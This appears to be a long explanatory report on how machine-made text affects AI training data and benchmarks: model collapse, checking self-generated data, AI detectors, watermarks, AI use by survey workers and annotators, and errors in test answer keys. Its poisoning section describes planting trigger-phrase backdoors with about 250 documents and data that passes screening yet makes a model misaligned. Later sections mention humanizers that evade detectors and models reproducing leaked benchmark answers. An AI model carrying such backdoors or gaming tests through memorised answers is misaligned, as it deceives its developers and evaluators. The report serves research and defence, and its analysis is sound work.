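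Schaeffer and colleagues think the replacement experiments poorly represent how developers train large models. Older text stays online after a model is trained, and the next model learns from old and new text together. They conclude that a catastrophic decline is unlikely. Two of them, Schaeffer and Sanmi Koyejo, had also worked on the accumulation paper, so their conclusion is not independent, but they seem to be right about web text. Replacement may better describe narrower cases. A hospital that trains only on its most recent notes would come quite close to it if staff drafted most of those notes with the previous model.

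Schaeffer and colleagues also point out that collapse can be extremely slow. If each generation draws its data at random from the last one's, the number of rounds before only one item is left grows with the size of the dataset. For a dataset as large as the public web, it would take trillions of models. But rare items can disappear much sooner. An item that appears once in a large dataset has about a 37% chance of being absent from a random redraw of the same size. A language model doesn't copy its data this way, so the figure is only a guide. They do expect some rare cases to disappear, with more of the harm falling on minority groups, but say nobody knows how many or how quickly. With medical data, I worry less about averages than about unusual patients, who barely affect an average score.

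 Unusual patients are often the reason for collecting such data at all.

New real data help, even when nobody can tell them apart from machine-made data. Turgeman and Tirer show that the fitted bell curve approaches the true one as long as some fixed share of each new batch is real, however small. *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (Wang, Niu and Li, 2026) proves a similar result for a much wider range of models and shows how the real share limits the speed. If a model's error on clean data halves whenever the data increase fourfold, about the same guarantee holds for mixed data when at least half of each batch is real. If a tenth is real, the error is only guaranteed to halve when the number of rounds increases about 1,000-fold. That guarantee is of little practical use, though the error could fall faster.

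Wang and colleagues add that if the real data are biased, the models settle on the biased answer. A steady supply of human data therefore keeps a model close to what people provide, including their shared mistakes.

### Choosing which machine-made data to keep

Developers use synthetic data deliberately, and often successfully, so it matters which data somebody has checked and how. The type of synthetic data also matters, even before anyone checks it. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) reports that most of the benefit in pretraining came from having a model rephrase existing text and mixing the result with natural text. Textbook-style passages composed by a model often made performance worse, even when mixed with a large proportion of natural text. Rephrased text may work better because its content still comes from something a person wrote.

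In *Escaping Collapse*, Amin, Babakniya and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of checking. They had Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, attempt 7,000 school mathematics problems and 374 short programming tasks, trained it on its own answers, and repeated this for five rounds. The table shows its accuracy on separate test problems and that of a copy trained once on human-written solutions.

| Training | Mathematics | Programming |
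|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 21.9% | 27.4% |
| Its own answers, unchecked | 15.3% | 19.4% |
| Only its own correct answers | 37.1% | 32.0% |
| Its own correct answers, plus outside answers to problems it failed | 44.6% | 32.8% |
| Solutions written by people | 36.9% | 25.8% |

Training on unchecked answers made the model worse, while training on checked answers worked at least as well as training on human solutions. People still contributed, because the check relied on problems with known answers. The "outside answers", some of them wrong, came from another copy of Gemma that stood in for human annotators. The programming set is too small for the difference between 32.0% and 32.8% to mean much.

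Training the model only on its own correct answers made it more reliable at tasks it could already solve, but did not widen the range of tasks it could solve. On the programming tasks it trained on, its success rate on a single try rose from 23% to 63%, while the share it could solve at least once in 32 tries stayed at about 70%. Adding the outside answers raised that share to 84%. Checking can only select from answers the model produces, so correct answers to the tasks it never solves have to come from another source.

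Amin and colleagues also calculated how much outside help is enough. In their procedure, the model's correct answers go into the training data, and the problems it failed go to an outside source. If a share β of the outside answers is right and the developer will accept a share ε of errors in the end, the number of rounds needed is at most about

(ln(2/ε) + 2) ÷ β + 1.

Getting 95% of the training problems right takes 13 rounds if half of the outside answers are correct and 58 if only a tenth are. Poor human answers slow the process down but don't stop it. However, the share of correct outside answers, β, has to hold for the hardest remaining problems as well as the easy ones, and the proof assumes that the check on the model's answers never makes a mistake. That assumption is fair for arithmetic, but nobody has such a check for a summary of a patient's history.

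Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, who include several of the researchers behind *Strong Model Collapse*, worked out how good an imperfect check needs to be. In their simplest case, a model labels examples yes or no, and a checker keeps a share φ of the correct labels and a share ψ of the wrong ones. With enough data, a new model learns the right rule whenever the proportion of wrong labels before checking is below

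φ ÷ (φ + ψ).

Suppose a checker keeps 80% of correct labels and 20% of wrong ones, so the threshold is 80%. If 70 labels in every 100 are wrong, the checker keeps 24 correct labels and 14 wrong ones. Most of the kept labels are correct, so the new model can learn the right rule even though 37% of its training labels are wrong. If 85 in every 100 are wrong, the checker keeps 12 correct labels and 17 wrong ones, and the new model learns the opposite of the truth.

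Like Condorcet's theorem, this assumes that mistakes are independent. A checker that makes the same mistake as the model that produced the labels will let that mistake through, however accurate the checker is overall.

Feng and colleagues' experiments suggest that a model often produces good answers without being able to pick them out. They trained one to calculate eigenvalues, a standard problem in linear algebra. Its first answer was within 1% of the truth on 20% of problems. When it produced 50 candidates for each problem, at least one was that accurate on 60% of problems, but the candidate it rated most probable was that accurate on only 19%.

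A more capable model is not necessarily a better checker. When Llama-3 selected from news summaries written by the older Llama-2, the selected summaries were worse training data than those Llama-2 selected itself. Measuring φ and ψ on a sample of the actual data is a better way to choose a checker than relying on its general ability, but it requires a sample with correct answers that are already trusted.

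### Data that look clean and still do harm

All these checks look for wrong answers, but in 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that data with nothing visibly wrong changed a model's behaviour, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes and repeats the experiment. The researchers tell a model that it loves cats and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard replies containing anything but numbers and separators, then train a second copy of the model on the rest. When they ask this copy for its favourite animal, it sometimes chooses cats, although its training data contained no mention of animals.

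The instruction about cats probably slightly alters which digits the first model picks, though a person reading the lists would see only numbers. The adjustment that teaches the second copy to reproduce those digits can also give it the preference.

Nief and colleagues found subliminal learning to be fragile. It appeared when they trained a small add-on to the model, a common way to save money, and disappeared when they adjusted the whole model. It also depended on the context. In one test, the model mentioned a wolf in 50% of its replies when given the same opening instruction as in training, 13% when given none, and 9% before training. They could not examine the OpenAI models in which Cloud and colleagues had found the effect most reliably, because the company does not disclose how it trains them for customers. Subliminal learning therefore seems unlikely to cause much accidental harm,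 but it shows that reading every item is not always enough.

Deliberate poisoning is a more serious concern. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that a small and nearly constant number of documents could plant a hidden behaviour in models of different sizes. Sackley's *Why Data Provenance will Define the Next Phase of AI Governance* puts the number at 250 documents, or 0.00016% of the training data, for a model with 13 billion parameters. The behaviour appears only when a particular word or phrase triggers it. The institutions tested only whether they could make the models produce gibberish, so their result does not establish how many documents a more dangerous behaviour would need.

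Still, it undermines the idea that a large dataset dilutes a few bad items. Other text on the same subject usually outweighs a false sentence, but no other text offsets a trigger phrase that appears nowhere else. If the number of bad documents needed stays constant, their share shrinks as datasets grow, so a limit on the percentage of bad data offers little protection. Spot checks would not help much either. If the 250 documents are of average length, someone who read 10,000 random documents would have about a 1.6% chance of seeing even one of them.

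Sackley argues that audits should examine training data as well as models' outputs, and that Britain has no standard for what counts as a trusted dataset. In October 2026, *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, by Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic, strengthened the case for tracing data to its source. It showed that data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned, meaning the model acts against its developers' intentions.

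Content vetting does little to prevent harms of this kind, because the individual items may look harmless or be too few to find. Source vetting can do more, because a developer who knows that a model wrote a list of numbers, and what instructions it was given, can leave the list out of the training data even if nothing in it looks wrong. But much of the text on the web has no reliable record of who or what wrote it.

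## How can one tell whether a person produced the data?

When a text has no reliable record of its origin, a developer must judge from other evidence whether a person wrote it. The wording may resemble a model's, or the company that runs the model may have put a hidden statistical mark in the text. If the developer pays people for data, software can record how they type, and researchers have sometimes read what paid contributors asked a chatbot.

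One can no longer safely assume that a person wrote what appears online. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled more than five million web pages from 2019 to 2026 and estimated that by August 2026 about 24% of pages contained text that a model had written or edited. The share was 11.6% on the most central sites, such as those of the Internet Archive and the European Union, and 27.5% on the least connected ones, which mostly belong to small businesses, local organisations and individuals.

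### What detectors can recognise

Some detectors measure how predictable a text is, because language models tend to choose more predictable words than people do. Binoculars, a free detector, compares the perplexity of a passage under two closely related models. Pangram, a commercial detector, is a model trained on examples of human and machine text. General-purpose chatbots can now detect machine text too, without special training.

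*Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) compared these approaches on 36,427 documents from 24 public collections. Pangram 4.1 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon each caught 97% of the texts written entirely by a model. Of 9,687 English documents almost certainly written by people, Pangram wrongly flagged none and Carbon flagged one. Chatbots have improved quickly at this task. On a smaller sample, GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, was 55% accurate, little better than guessing, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was 94% accurate.

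One of the researchers works for Pangram's maker and another for Google DeepMind, but the best detectors have also done well in other tests. *MELD* (2026) compared how much machine text each detector caught when it wrongly flagged 1% of human text. Two commercial detectors caught more than 99%, GPTZero caught 95.7% and Binoculars caught 69.5%. GPTZero's figure fell to 92.9% when the test included texts altered to evade detection.

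### Why the base rate matters

Suppose a detector catches 95% of machine text and wrongly flags 1% of human text, which is close to GPTZero's result. How far anyone should trust its flags depends on the base rate, the share of items that were machine-made to begin with. For a collection of 10,000 items:

| | 1% machine-made | 20% machine-made |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-made items | 100 | 2,000 |
| Machine-made items flagged | 95 | 1,900 |
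| Human items | 9,900 | 8,000 |
| Human items wrongly flagged | 99 | 80 |
| Share of flags that are right | 49% | 96% |
| Machine-made share of the unflagged items | 0.05% | 1.2% |

The general formula is

share of flags that are right = d × b ÷ (d × b + f × (1 − b)),

where d is the share of machine text the detector catches, f the share of human text it wrongly flags, and b the base rate.

A detector whose flags are wrong half the time does not justify accusing anyone, but it can still help clean a large collection. In the case shown in the left-hand column, a developer who deletes everything flagged removes 95% of the machine text and only 1% of the human text. That loss is small if the deleted human items are typical of the rest, but detectors may make more mistakes with some groups of writers than with others.

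When machine text is rare, the false-positive rate, f, matters much more than the detection rate. If 1% of documents were machine-written and Carbon performed as it did on the benchmark documents, about 99% of its flags would be right. But Carbon also flagged 0.5% of 812 news articles published after the models' release that Pangram had labelled human. If all those flags were mistakes, and the same rate applied elsewhere, the share of correct flags would fall to about 66%. Desai and colleagues could not tell whether the flags were mistakes, because nobody had verified who wrote the articles. The best evidence that a person wrote something is often that it is older than the models, so researchers can measure false positives well on old text but only poorly on the new text that developers need to check.

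Visokay and colleagues used old text in this way. Pages from before 2022 showed them how often their detectors flagged human writing, and they corrected their later counts accordingly. The simplest version of the correction is

true share = (flagged share − f) ÷ (d − f).

In the left-hand column of the table, the detector flags 194 items, or 1.94%, nearly double the true figure. The correction gives (1.94 − 1) ÷ (95 − 1), or 1%. Visokay and colleagues also let the error rates vary with language, type of site and length of text. This matters because Binoculars caught only 15% of the machine text in their non-English test. They therefore used it only on English pages.

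### Text with two authors

Many texts are partly human and partly machine-made, which these calculations ignore. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) had a Gemini model polish 642 published abstracts. The detectors Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the unpolished abstracts from 2013 to 2015. They flagged between 38% and 80% of the polished versions, depending on the detector and the period. When the researchers ran the machine-written and polished versions through a "humanizer", a program that rewrites text to get past detectors, the detectors flagged fewer than 4%. So an author who openly uses a model to improve the prose is more likely to be flagged than one who runs a model's draft through a humanizer.

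The flags on the polished abstracts were not exactly mistakes, since a model had chosen some of the words and its instructions asked for better and more human-sounding prose, which goes well beyond correcting grammar. Some detectors have a separate "mixed" label for such cases, but counting it as machine text leads to more false positives. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested detectors on essays from before ChatGPT. GPTZero's false-positive rate rose about tenfold when the researchers counted "mixed" labels and also accepted less confident labels.

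Whether a polished text belongs in a human-vetted collection depends on what the collection is for. A developer who wants examples of how people write should probably leave it out, but a developer who wants a physician's judgement should care more about who decided on the answer than about who chose the words.

Detectors are less dependable at telling whether a text's ideas came from a person. Desai and colleagues asked models to judge a text's ideas separately from its prose. Some of the texts were stories that people had written in their own words from a model's ideas. Claude Fable 5.2 identified the ideas as a machine's in 98% of these stories, but Gemini 4 Argon did so in only 30%. And when an annotator only gives a rating or chooses between two replies, there is no wording to examine.

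### Scoring a whole corpus

A developer deciding whether to use a large collection may only need to know roughly how much of it is machine-made. Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, tried to estimate this from the collection as a whole. They measured how varied its vocabulary was, how sharply its rare phrases thinned out, and how much three small language models disagreed about how predictable it was. Their score is the distance between these measurements and those of text known to be human:

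score = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)).

Here f is the list of three measurements, μ is their average in human text, and Σ describes how much they normally vary and overlap. A difference therefore counts for more if it is rare in human collections.

The tests so far are very small. In the main one, the researchers built 20-document collections from eight ordinary sentences and six repetitive templates. The score's rank correlation with the true share of contamination was 0.93, but vocabulary alone did better, at 0.97. The researchers wrote the repetitive "machine" sentences themselves, so a fluent model's output would be much harder to spot. They had not yet compared their score with the obvious alternative of running an ordinary detector on every document and averaging the results.

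Their results suggest that the alarm threshold for any such tool should be set using different documents from those that define "normal". When they used the same 15 documents for both, the alarm went off for up to 21% of clean samples instead of the intended 5%. With a separate set of documents, it went off for between 4% and 7%. For now, the corrected averages of Visokay and colleagues seem a better guide to how much of a collection is machine-made.

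### Watermarks

Providers of generative AI can mark their systems' output so that software can detect it, and the European Union's AI Act has required them to do so since 2 August 2026. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) describes how two large providers do this. Google has watermarked Gemini's text since 2024 with a method called SynthID-Text, and Anthropic says that every Claude model released after 2 August uses a watermark based on the same approach.

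At most points in a sentence, a model has several acceptable next words. SynthID-Text draws a few candidates, uses a secret key to give each a random-looking score, and runs a knockout tournament in which the higher score wins. The text reads normally, but anyone with the key can check whether high-scoring words turn up more often than expected by chance.

In a simplified version, the key marks half of all words as favoured, so human text contains about 50% favoured words. Suppose watermarked text contains 60%. A 25-word watermarked answer would then have about 15 favoured words, compared with 12.5 in human text, but human answers of that length often vary by 2.5 either way, so the difference is weak evidence of a watermark. A 400-word watermarked answer would have about 240, compared with 200 in human text, and the usual variation at that length is only 10. Only about one human passage of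 400 words in 27,000 would reach 240 by chance.

This is why a watermark works poorly on short answers. It also works poorly on computer code, where the model often has only one sensible choice. When Nemecek and colleagues tested the public version of SynthID-Text on two open models, detection on code was close to chance. *Watermarking* (2026) notes that editing and paraphrasing also weaken the signal.

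A clear watermark in a long passage should be stronger evidence than a resemblance to machine prose, but it shows only that a model was involved. If a physician asks Claude to tidy up her own paragraph, the result carries the watermark. A missing watermark is weak evidence of a human author, because the text may come from an older model or one run on a personal computer, or it may be watermarked text that somebody has reworded. Outsiders also cannot yet measure the error rates of the systems Google and Anthropic actually use. Anthropic has promised a public tool for checking text, but Nemecek and colleagues had no such tool for testing either company's system.

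### Records of how people type

People who collect data from paid contributors can watch the work being done. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) gave an early warning that they might need to. The researchers paid workers a dollar each to summarise medical abstracts on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and recorded their keystrokes. The detector GPTZero recognised only six of ten test summaries they had made with ChatGPT, so they trained their own detector for this task. It classed 15 of the workers' 46 summaries (33%) as machine-made at a strict threshold and 21 (46%) at a looser one.

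The keystrokes were a partial check on the detector. Workers had typed five of the summaries in full, and the detector classed all five as human. The other 41 contained pasted text, but this was often a phrase from the original abstract, so pasting alone is weak evidence that a worker used an LLM. The same caution applies to the finding in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* that 45% of participants in a pilot study copied or pasted on a page with an open question.

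That pilot used Prolific, a platform that recruits people for research. Prolific offers its clients a check that looks at more than 15 kinds of behaviour, including pasting and switching between browser tabs. In the company's own tests, 98.7% of the answers the check flagged did involve AI, and it wrongly flagged 0.6% of genuine answers. Both figures can be true only if at least about 31% of the test answers involved AI. If only 1% of the answers in a study involved AI, at most about 63% of the flags would be right, even if the check caught every case.

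### Programs that take surveys by themselves

Typing records may not reveal a program that imitates human typing. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built such a program using o4-mini, an OpenAI model. It gave each imaginary respondent an age, income and education, kept track of that respondent's earlier answers, and typed one letter at a time with plausible mistakes. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of attention checks, which are questions meant to catch careless respondents. One question had instructions for humans to type 17 and for language models to type the first five digits of pi, and the program typed 17 every time.

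Westwood showed that sensible survey answers no longer prove that a person gave them, but did not measure how many programs take real surveys. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that completing a survey from a link is much easier than keeping up a believable account on a platform that tracks its members over time. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it, but the distinction is fair.

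Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, first gave 12 tests to 211 people in person, so they knew that every participant was human. More than 16% of them failed some of the tests, which would have produced many false alarms online. The researchers kept five tests that people rarely failed and AI agents often failed. These included typing patterns, questions that models can answer but few people can, and instructions in transparent text that only a program would read.

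Of the people tested in person, 2.4% failed at least one of the five tests. Online, 6% did on Prolific, 20% on Qualtrics and 41% on Mechanical Turk. The Prolific rate was not statistically different from the in-person rate. Some of those who failed online were probably people who had pasted text or looked things up, so these rates don't measure how many participants were AI agents.

The tests caught every agent whose designer did not know what the tests were. A designer who knew all the tests built an agent that they never caught, but it took 22.5 minutes and cost $6.23 to complete a survey that paid $1. This cost protects surveys only while it exceeds what the agent can earn.

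### What workers asked ChatGPT

The most direct evidence comes from *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026). In an earlier study, 767 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly had donated their chat histories. The researchers later asked them for their Prolific records, and 408 sent usable ones, covering 712,930 submissions to more than 127,000 studies between December 2022 and February 2026.

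The researchers matched times and found 12,564 submissions during which the worker had sent ChatGPT a message. They used another OpenAI model to classify whether ChatGPT had supplied any part of an answer in those exchanges. The model classified 7,100 submissions this way, or 1.00% of all submissions, with a margin of error from 0.72% to 1.32%. The lead author checked 100 of the overlapping submissions by hand and agreed with the model's classification on 88.

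A few workers made most of the assisted submissions. The top 5%, or 21 people, made 64% of them, about 217 each. The other 387 averaged fewer than seven each, out of some 1,700 submissions per worker. Without those 21 people, the overall rate of assistance would have been 0.40%. The rate did not rise detectably over the three years. Most workers also seem to have asked for help with particular questions rather than whole studies, since 40% of the assisted submissions contained only one exchange with ChatGPT.

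Researchers paid for 99.6% of the assisted submissions they approved or rejected, compared with 99.7% of the others. They paid for all 60 of the assisted submissions where the chat showed that the study prohibited AI. Just over half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers, which Prolific's check for AI-written answers does not cover.

The 1% figure could be too low, because three-quarters of the workers also used other chatbots, whose records the researchers did not have. Workers with something to hide may also have been less willing to donate their histories, although those who declined to share their Prolific records used ChatGPT about as much as those who agreed. The figure could also be too high, because people who use ChatGPT every week, as these workers did, probably rely on it more than the average Prolific worker does.

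If 1% is about right, a detector like the one in the table would be wrong on about half the submissions it flagged. But because AI use is concentrated among a few workers, it is more useful to look at each person's record. Out of 100 written submissions, the detector would flag about one if the worker was honest and about 20 if the worker used AI for a fifth of them. This assumes that the detector's mistakes are independent, but it could repeatedly flag an honest worker whose natural style resembles a model's.

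### Contractors who train AI models

Annotators have also been using AI. In September, Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, an article for the news site 404 Media, that several contractors had been fired for it. They worked for companies that supply OpenAI with people to rate and improve ChatGPT's replies, on projects that can involve more than ten thousand contractors. One contractor said that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught". Mercor, which employed two of Cox's sources, said that its contracts prohibit using language models and that it removes anyone it confirms has used one.

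Reviewers of this work were told in an internal document not to use AI detectors, because the detectors are unreliable, and to "judge the overall pattern, not one clue". They looked for repeated words, certain punctuation and very fast work. Judging the pattern makes sense for the same reason as looking at a worker's whole record, but these clues are weak, and nobody has published the reviewers' error rate. Another contractor told Cox they sometimes chose the worst reply on purpose, so even proof that a person made a rating does not show that the rating was honest.

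### Can all of these findings be true?

Westwood showed what a program can do, while Sehgal and colleagues counted how often people asked a chatbot for help. They also found that 68% of their workers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, which is compatible with a rate of 1% because each worker had made many submissions.

The 2023 figure of 33% to 46% comes from a task that Veselovsky and colleagues chose partly because it was tedious for people and easy for a chatbot. An average across thousands of studies can hide high rates of AI use on tasks like that. If workers used AI on 40% of submissions to one study in fifty, and on 0.2% of submissions to the rest, the overall rate would be about 1%.

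We can't calculate a rate from the dismissals at OpenAI's suppliers, because Cox's sources did not say how much work they had done or how many colleagues had followed the rules. If 5% of ten thousand contractors were heavy users, those 500 people would be enough for their colleagues to see dismissals "all the time", as one contractor put it.

The 1% figure is good evidence about Prolific up to February 2026, but not about Mechanical Turk, where far more respondents failed the tests of Zhang and colleagues. It may not hold for annotation either. Sehgal and colleagues found more AI assistance on longer and better-paid tasks, and writing expert answers for a model is often long and well-paid work. That suggests a rate above 1% among annotators, although the threat of dismissal may keep it lower. A similar study of annotators' chat histories could answer the question, but contractors who had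 broken a ban on AI would have good reason not to take part.

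## How reliable are test questions vetted by experts?

The makers of difficult tests ask experts to check their questions and answers, but the amount of work this involves can vary greatly. Some experts answer each question before seeing the recorded answer. Others read the question and answer together and decide whether they look reasonable, which is much quicker but probably misses more mistakes.

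### Experts against people with a search engine

In 2023, David Rein and colleagues released GPQA, a test of 448 four-option questions written by specialists in biology, physics and chemistry. Other specialists in the same field, who had PhDs or were working towards them, tried to answer the questions blind. So did skilled people from outside the field, who could search the web freely and spent more than 30 minutes on average. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), the specialists chose the recorded answer 65% of the time, or 74% excluding answers they later recognised as mistakes. The outsiders chose it 34% of the time.

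The specialists' score is evidence that the questions have answers another specialist can find. If someone who hasn't seen the recorded answer arrives at it independently, it is probably right. When the two disagree, either could be wrong, so the 35% of disagreements will include hard questions as well as faulty ones. The outsiders' score shows how far searching gets someone without the training. Guessing alone would give 25%. If the outsiders knew the answers to a share k of the questions and guessed the rest, then

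k + 0.25 × (1 − k) = 0.34,

so k is 12%. Half an hour of searching gave them the answer to roughly one question in eight.

Developers usually report scores on GPQA Diamond, a selection of 198 questions that both specialists answered correctly and most of the outsiders got wrong. Requiring both specialists to match the recorded answer without seeing it removes most wrong answers. Suppose 10% of the recorded answers are wrong, and a specialist chooses the recorded answer 70% of the time when it is right and 10% of the time when it is wrong. If the specialists' mistakes are independent, both will match the recorded answer on 49% of the sound questions but only 1% of the faulty ones, and the faulty share falls from 10% to about 0.2%. In this example, the method also discards about half of the sound questions.

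When GPQA came out, GPT-4 scored 39% on Diamond. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that independently tests AI models, dropped Diamond from its main index because leading models scored too close to the top for the test to separate them.

### Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, wanted a test that would take longer to saturate. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes prizes of $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Nearly 1,000 people contributed. One question asks how many paired tendons a particular small bone in a hummingbird supports, and another asks for a translation of a Palmyrene inscription from a Roman tombstone.

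Several leading models tried each question before a person reviewed it. A question passed only if every model failed, except that one model could answer a multiple-choice question correctly, since it might have guessed. About 70,000 attempts produced 13,000 questions that passed. Human reviewers reduced these to 6,000 candidates, and the organisers published 2,500 and kept others private. OpenAI's o1, one of the strongest models of the time, scored 8%.

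The reviewers had graduate degrees in relevant fields, and each question received one to three reviews in the first round. But *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the organisers' later article in *Nature*, says that the organisers did not expect reviewers to verify each solution in full. Reviewers mainly judged whether a question followed the guidelines. For a stricter check, the organisers had students from leading American universities solve a sample of 200 questions from start to finish. The organisers then removed or revised the kinds of question that had caused trouble and repeated the check with another 200. From this they estimated that experts disagree with 15.4% of the published answers. With a sample of 200, the margin of error is about five percentage points either way.

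In 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for scientific research, used human experts and AI to audit the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It found that nearly 29% of the answers were wrong. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports this result and adds that the original reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question. The 29% applies only to these subjects, and mathematics makes up 41% of the exam. FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions that had passed its own checks.

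The organisers then commissioned their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions and found that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. Counting every question that at least one expert disputed raised the figure to 25%, so much of the gap between 18% and 29% seems to come from the counting rule. The organisers reasonably object to the stricter rule because, in several cases, one reviewer knew of something the others had missed, such as a decades-old paper, that confirmed the recorded answer. And if three reviewers each object wrongly to 5% of sound questions, at least one of them will object to 14%. But the organisers also let authors defend their questions, and an author with a prize or a co-authorship at stake has a reason to defend a bad one. The true error rate in these subjects could therefore be somewhat above 18%, but 29% looks too high.

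The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI have since issued HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 500 reasoning questions and 500 knowledge questions. Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the original with it in October 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, with 68% overall, 78% on reasoning and 58% on knowledge. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also scored 78% on reasoning, but 50% on knowledge. Models may be worse at recalling facts than at reasoning. The answer key may also contain more errors for the knowledge questions, because an obscure fact is harder to confirm than a calculation. Artificial Analysis gives no error rate for either half, so it is hard to say how much of the gap between reasoning and knowledge scores is due to the models.

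### What wrong answers do to a score

Suppose 8% of a test's recorded answers are wrong and no correct solver ever matches them. The score is then

score = true accuracy × (1 − 0.08).

The table shows how scores change on a test of 1,000 questions when the answer key is wrong on 80 of them. A model that is truly right 90% of the time scores 83%, and one that is right 95% of the time scores 87%. The gap shrinks from 5 points to 4.6, and no model can honestly score above 92%. While models are weak, people are unlikely to notice the errors in the key, because most of the answers marked wrong really are wrong.

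| True accuracy | Score | Apparent failures | Share of failures on questions with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46% | 540 | 15% |
| 90% | 83% | 172 | 47% |
| 95% | 87% | 126 | 63% |
| 99% | 91% | 89 | 90% |

The test contains the same 80 bad questions whichever model takes it, but they are easier to find among a strong model's failures. Most of the weakest model's failures are its own mistakes, while most of the strongest model's failures come from bad questions. So auditors tend to discover that a test has many bad questions at about the time it stops being useful for other reasons.

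Losing 0.4 points from the gap would be tolerable if models never matched the wrong answers. But a model can match one, for instance because it has picked up the same misconception as the person who wrote the question. If the weaker model does this on 60% of the bad questions and the stronger model never does, the weaker one gains 4.8 points and moves slightly ahead.

### Why hard tests collect mistakes

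A test maker who keeps only the questions that models fail will keep nearly every question with a wrong answer key, because a model that answers such a question correctly is marked wrong. If 5 of every 100 submitted questions are faulty and models can solve 80% of the sound ones, the filter keeps all 5 faulty questions and 19 of the 95 sound ones, so the faulty share rises from 5% to 21%. If models improve until they can solve 95% of the sound questions, the filter keeps fewer than 5 sound questions, and about half of the test is faulty.

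Humanity's Last Exam shows how a low rate of wrong answers among submissions can become a much higher rate among the questions that reach reviewers. Only about 19% of the 70,000 attempts stumped the models. If 3% of the attempts had wrong answers and all of those stumped the models, they would make up 16% of the 13,000 questions sent to reviewers, which is close to the disagreement rate that the organisers eventually found. This calculation is rough, since contributors could revise a question and try again, and reviewers must have caught some of the mistakes. The revisions may have made the problem worse, though, because the prize was the same whether a contributor made every model fail by making a question harder or just by making it ambiguous.

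GPQA Diamond also kept only questions that most outsiders got wrong, but two specialists had to reach the listed answer without seeing it, which made faulty questions less likely to stay in. The first version of a test may not need such a safeguard if models are still weak, but it becomes more important each time somebody makes a "hard subset". Artificial Analysis, for example, now uses 40 of the 70 physics questions in CritPt v2, having removed the 30 that seven leading models solved on every attempt. If four of the original 70 were faulty, all four would probably remain, and the faulty share would have risen from 6% to 10%.

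### Three engineers for every task

Programming benchmarks avoid some of these problems because a program can check the answer. SWE-bench, released in 2023, consists of real problems that users reported in 12 public programming projects. A model reads the report and changes the project's code. Hidden tests, taken from the programmers' own fix, then check whether the change works. The first version contained many vague reports and unfair tests. In 2024 OpenAI had engineers screen 1,699 of the tasks, three working independently on each, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

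By early 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9% and had almost stopped rising. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks that its o3 model could not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In one, the hidden tests load a function called "get_annotation", but the description never mentions that name, so a programmer who fixes the problem and names the function something else fails. In another, the tests check for three bugs although the description covers only one.

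OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model often failed, and faults are concentrated in such tasks, so the 59.4% is not an error rate for the whole benchmark. But even if the other 362 tasks are all sound, 82 of the 500 are faulty, or about 16%. A programmer who couldn't guess the hidden requirements would score at most about 84%, only three points above the best score at the time.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then had to withdraw the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Five engineers then reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, counted 200.

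Yet models had already scored 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro. If all 200 of those tasks were impossible, the highest possible score would be 73%. Some of the 200 instead had tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass, but leaving them out of the count of impossible tasks raises the maximum only to about 77%. Models must therefore have passed some tasks without being told the requirements. They may have guessed them or memorized the original fix.

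### Finding leaked questions

There is good evidence that models remembered some of SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One needed a setting called "edit_only" that the description did not specify, and the model wrote in its reasoning that the setting might have been added around version 4.1 of the software.

This is test leakage. To look for more of it, OpenAI had GPT-5 spend up to 15 turns per task trying to get three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to reveal the answers. All three reproduced parts of some tasks or their fixes word for word. Given only a task's identification code, Google's Gemini 3 Flash produced details of the description and the line numbers of the fix. This is hard to explain without leakage, but a failure to reproduce a task is much weaker evidence that it didn't leak, because training on a question can help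 a model answer it without enabling the model to repeat it.

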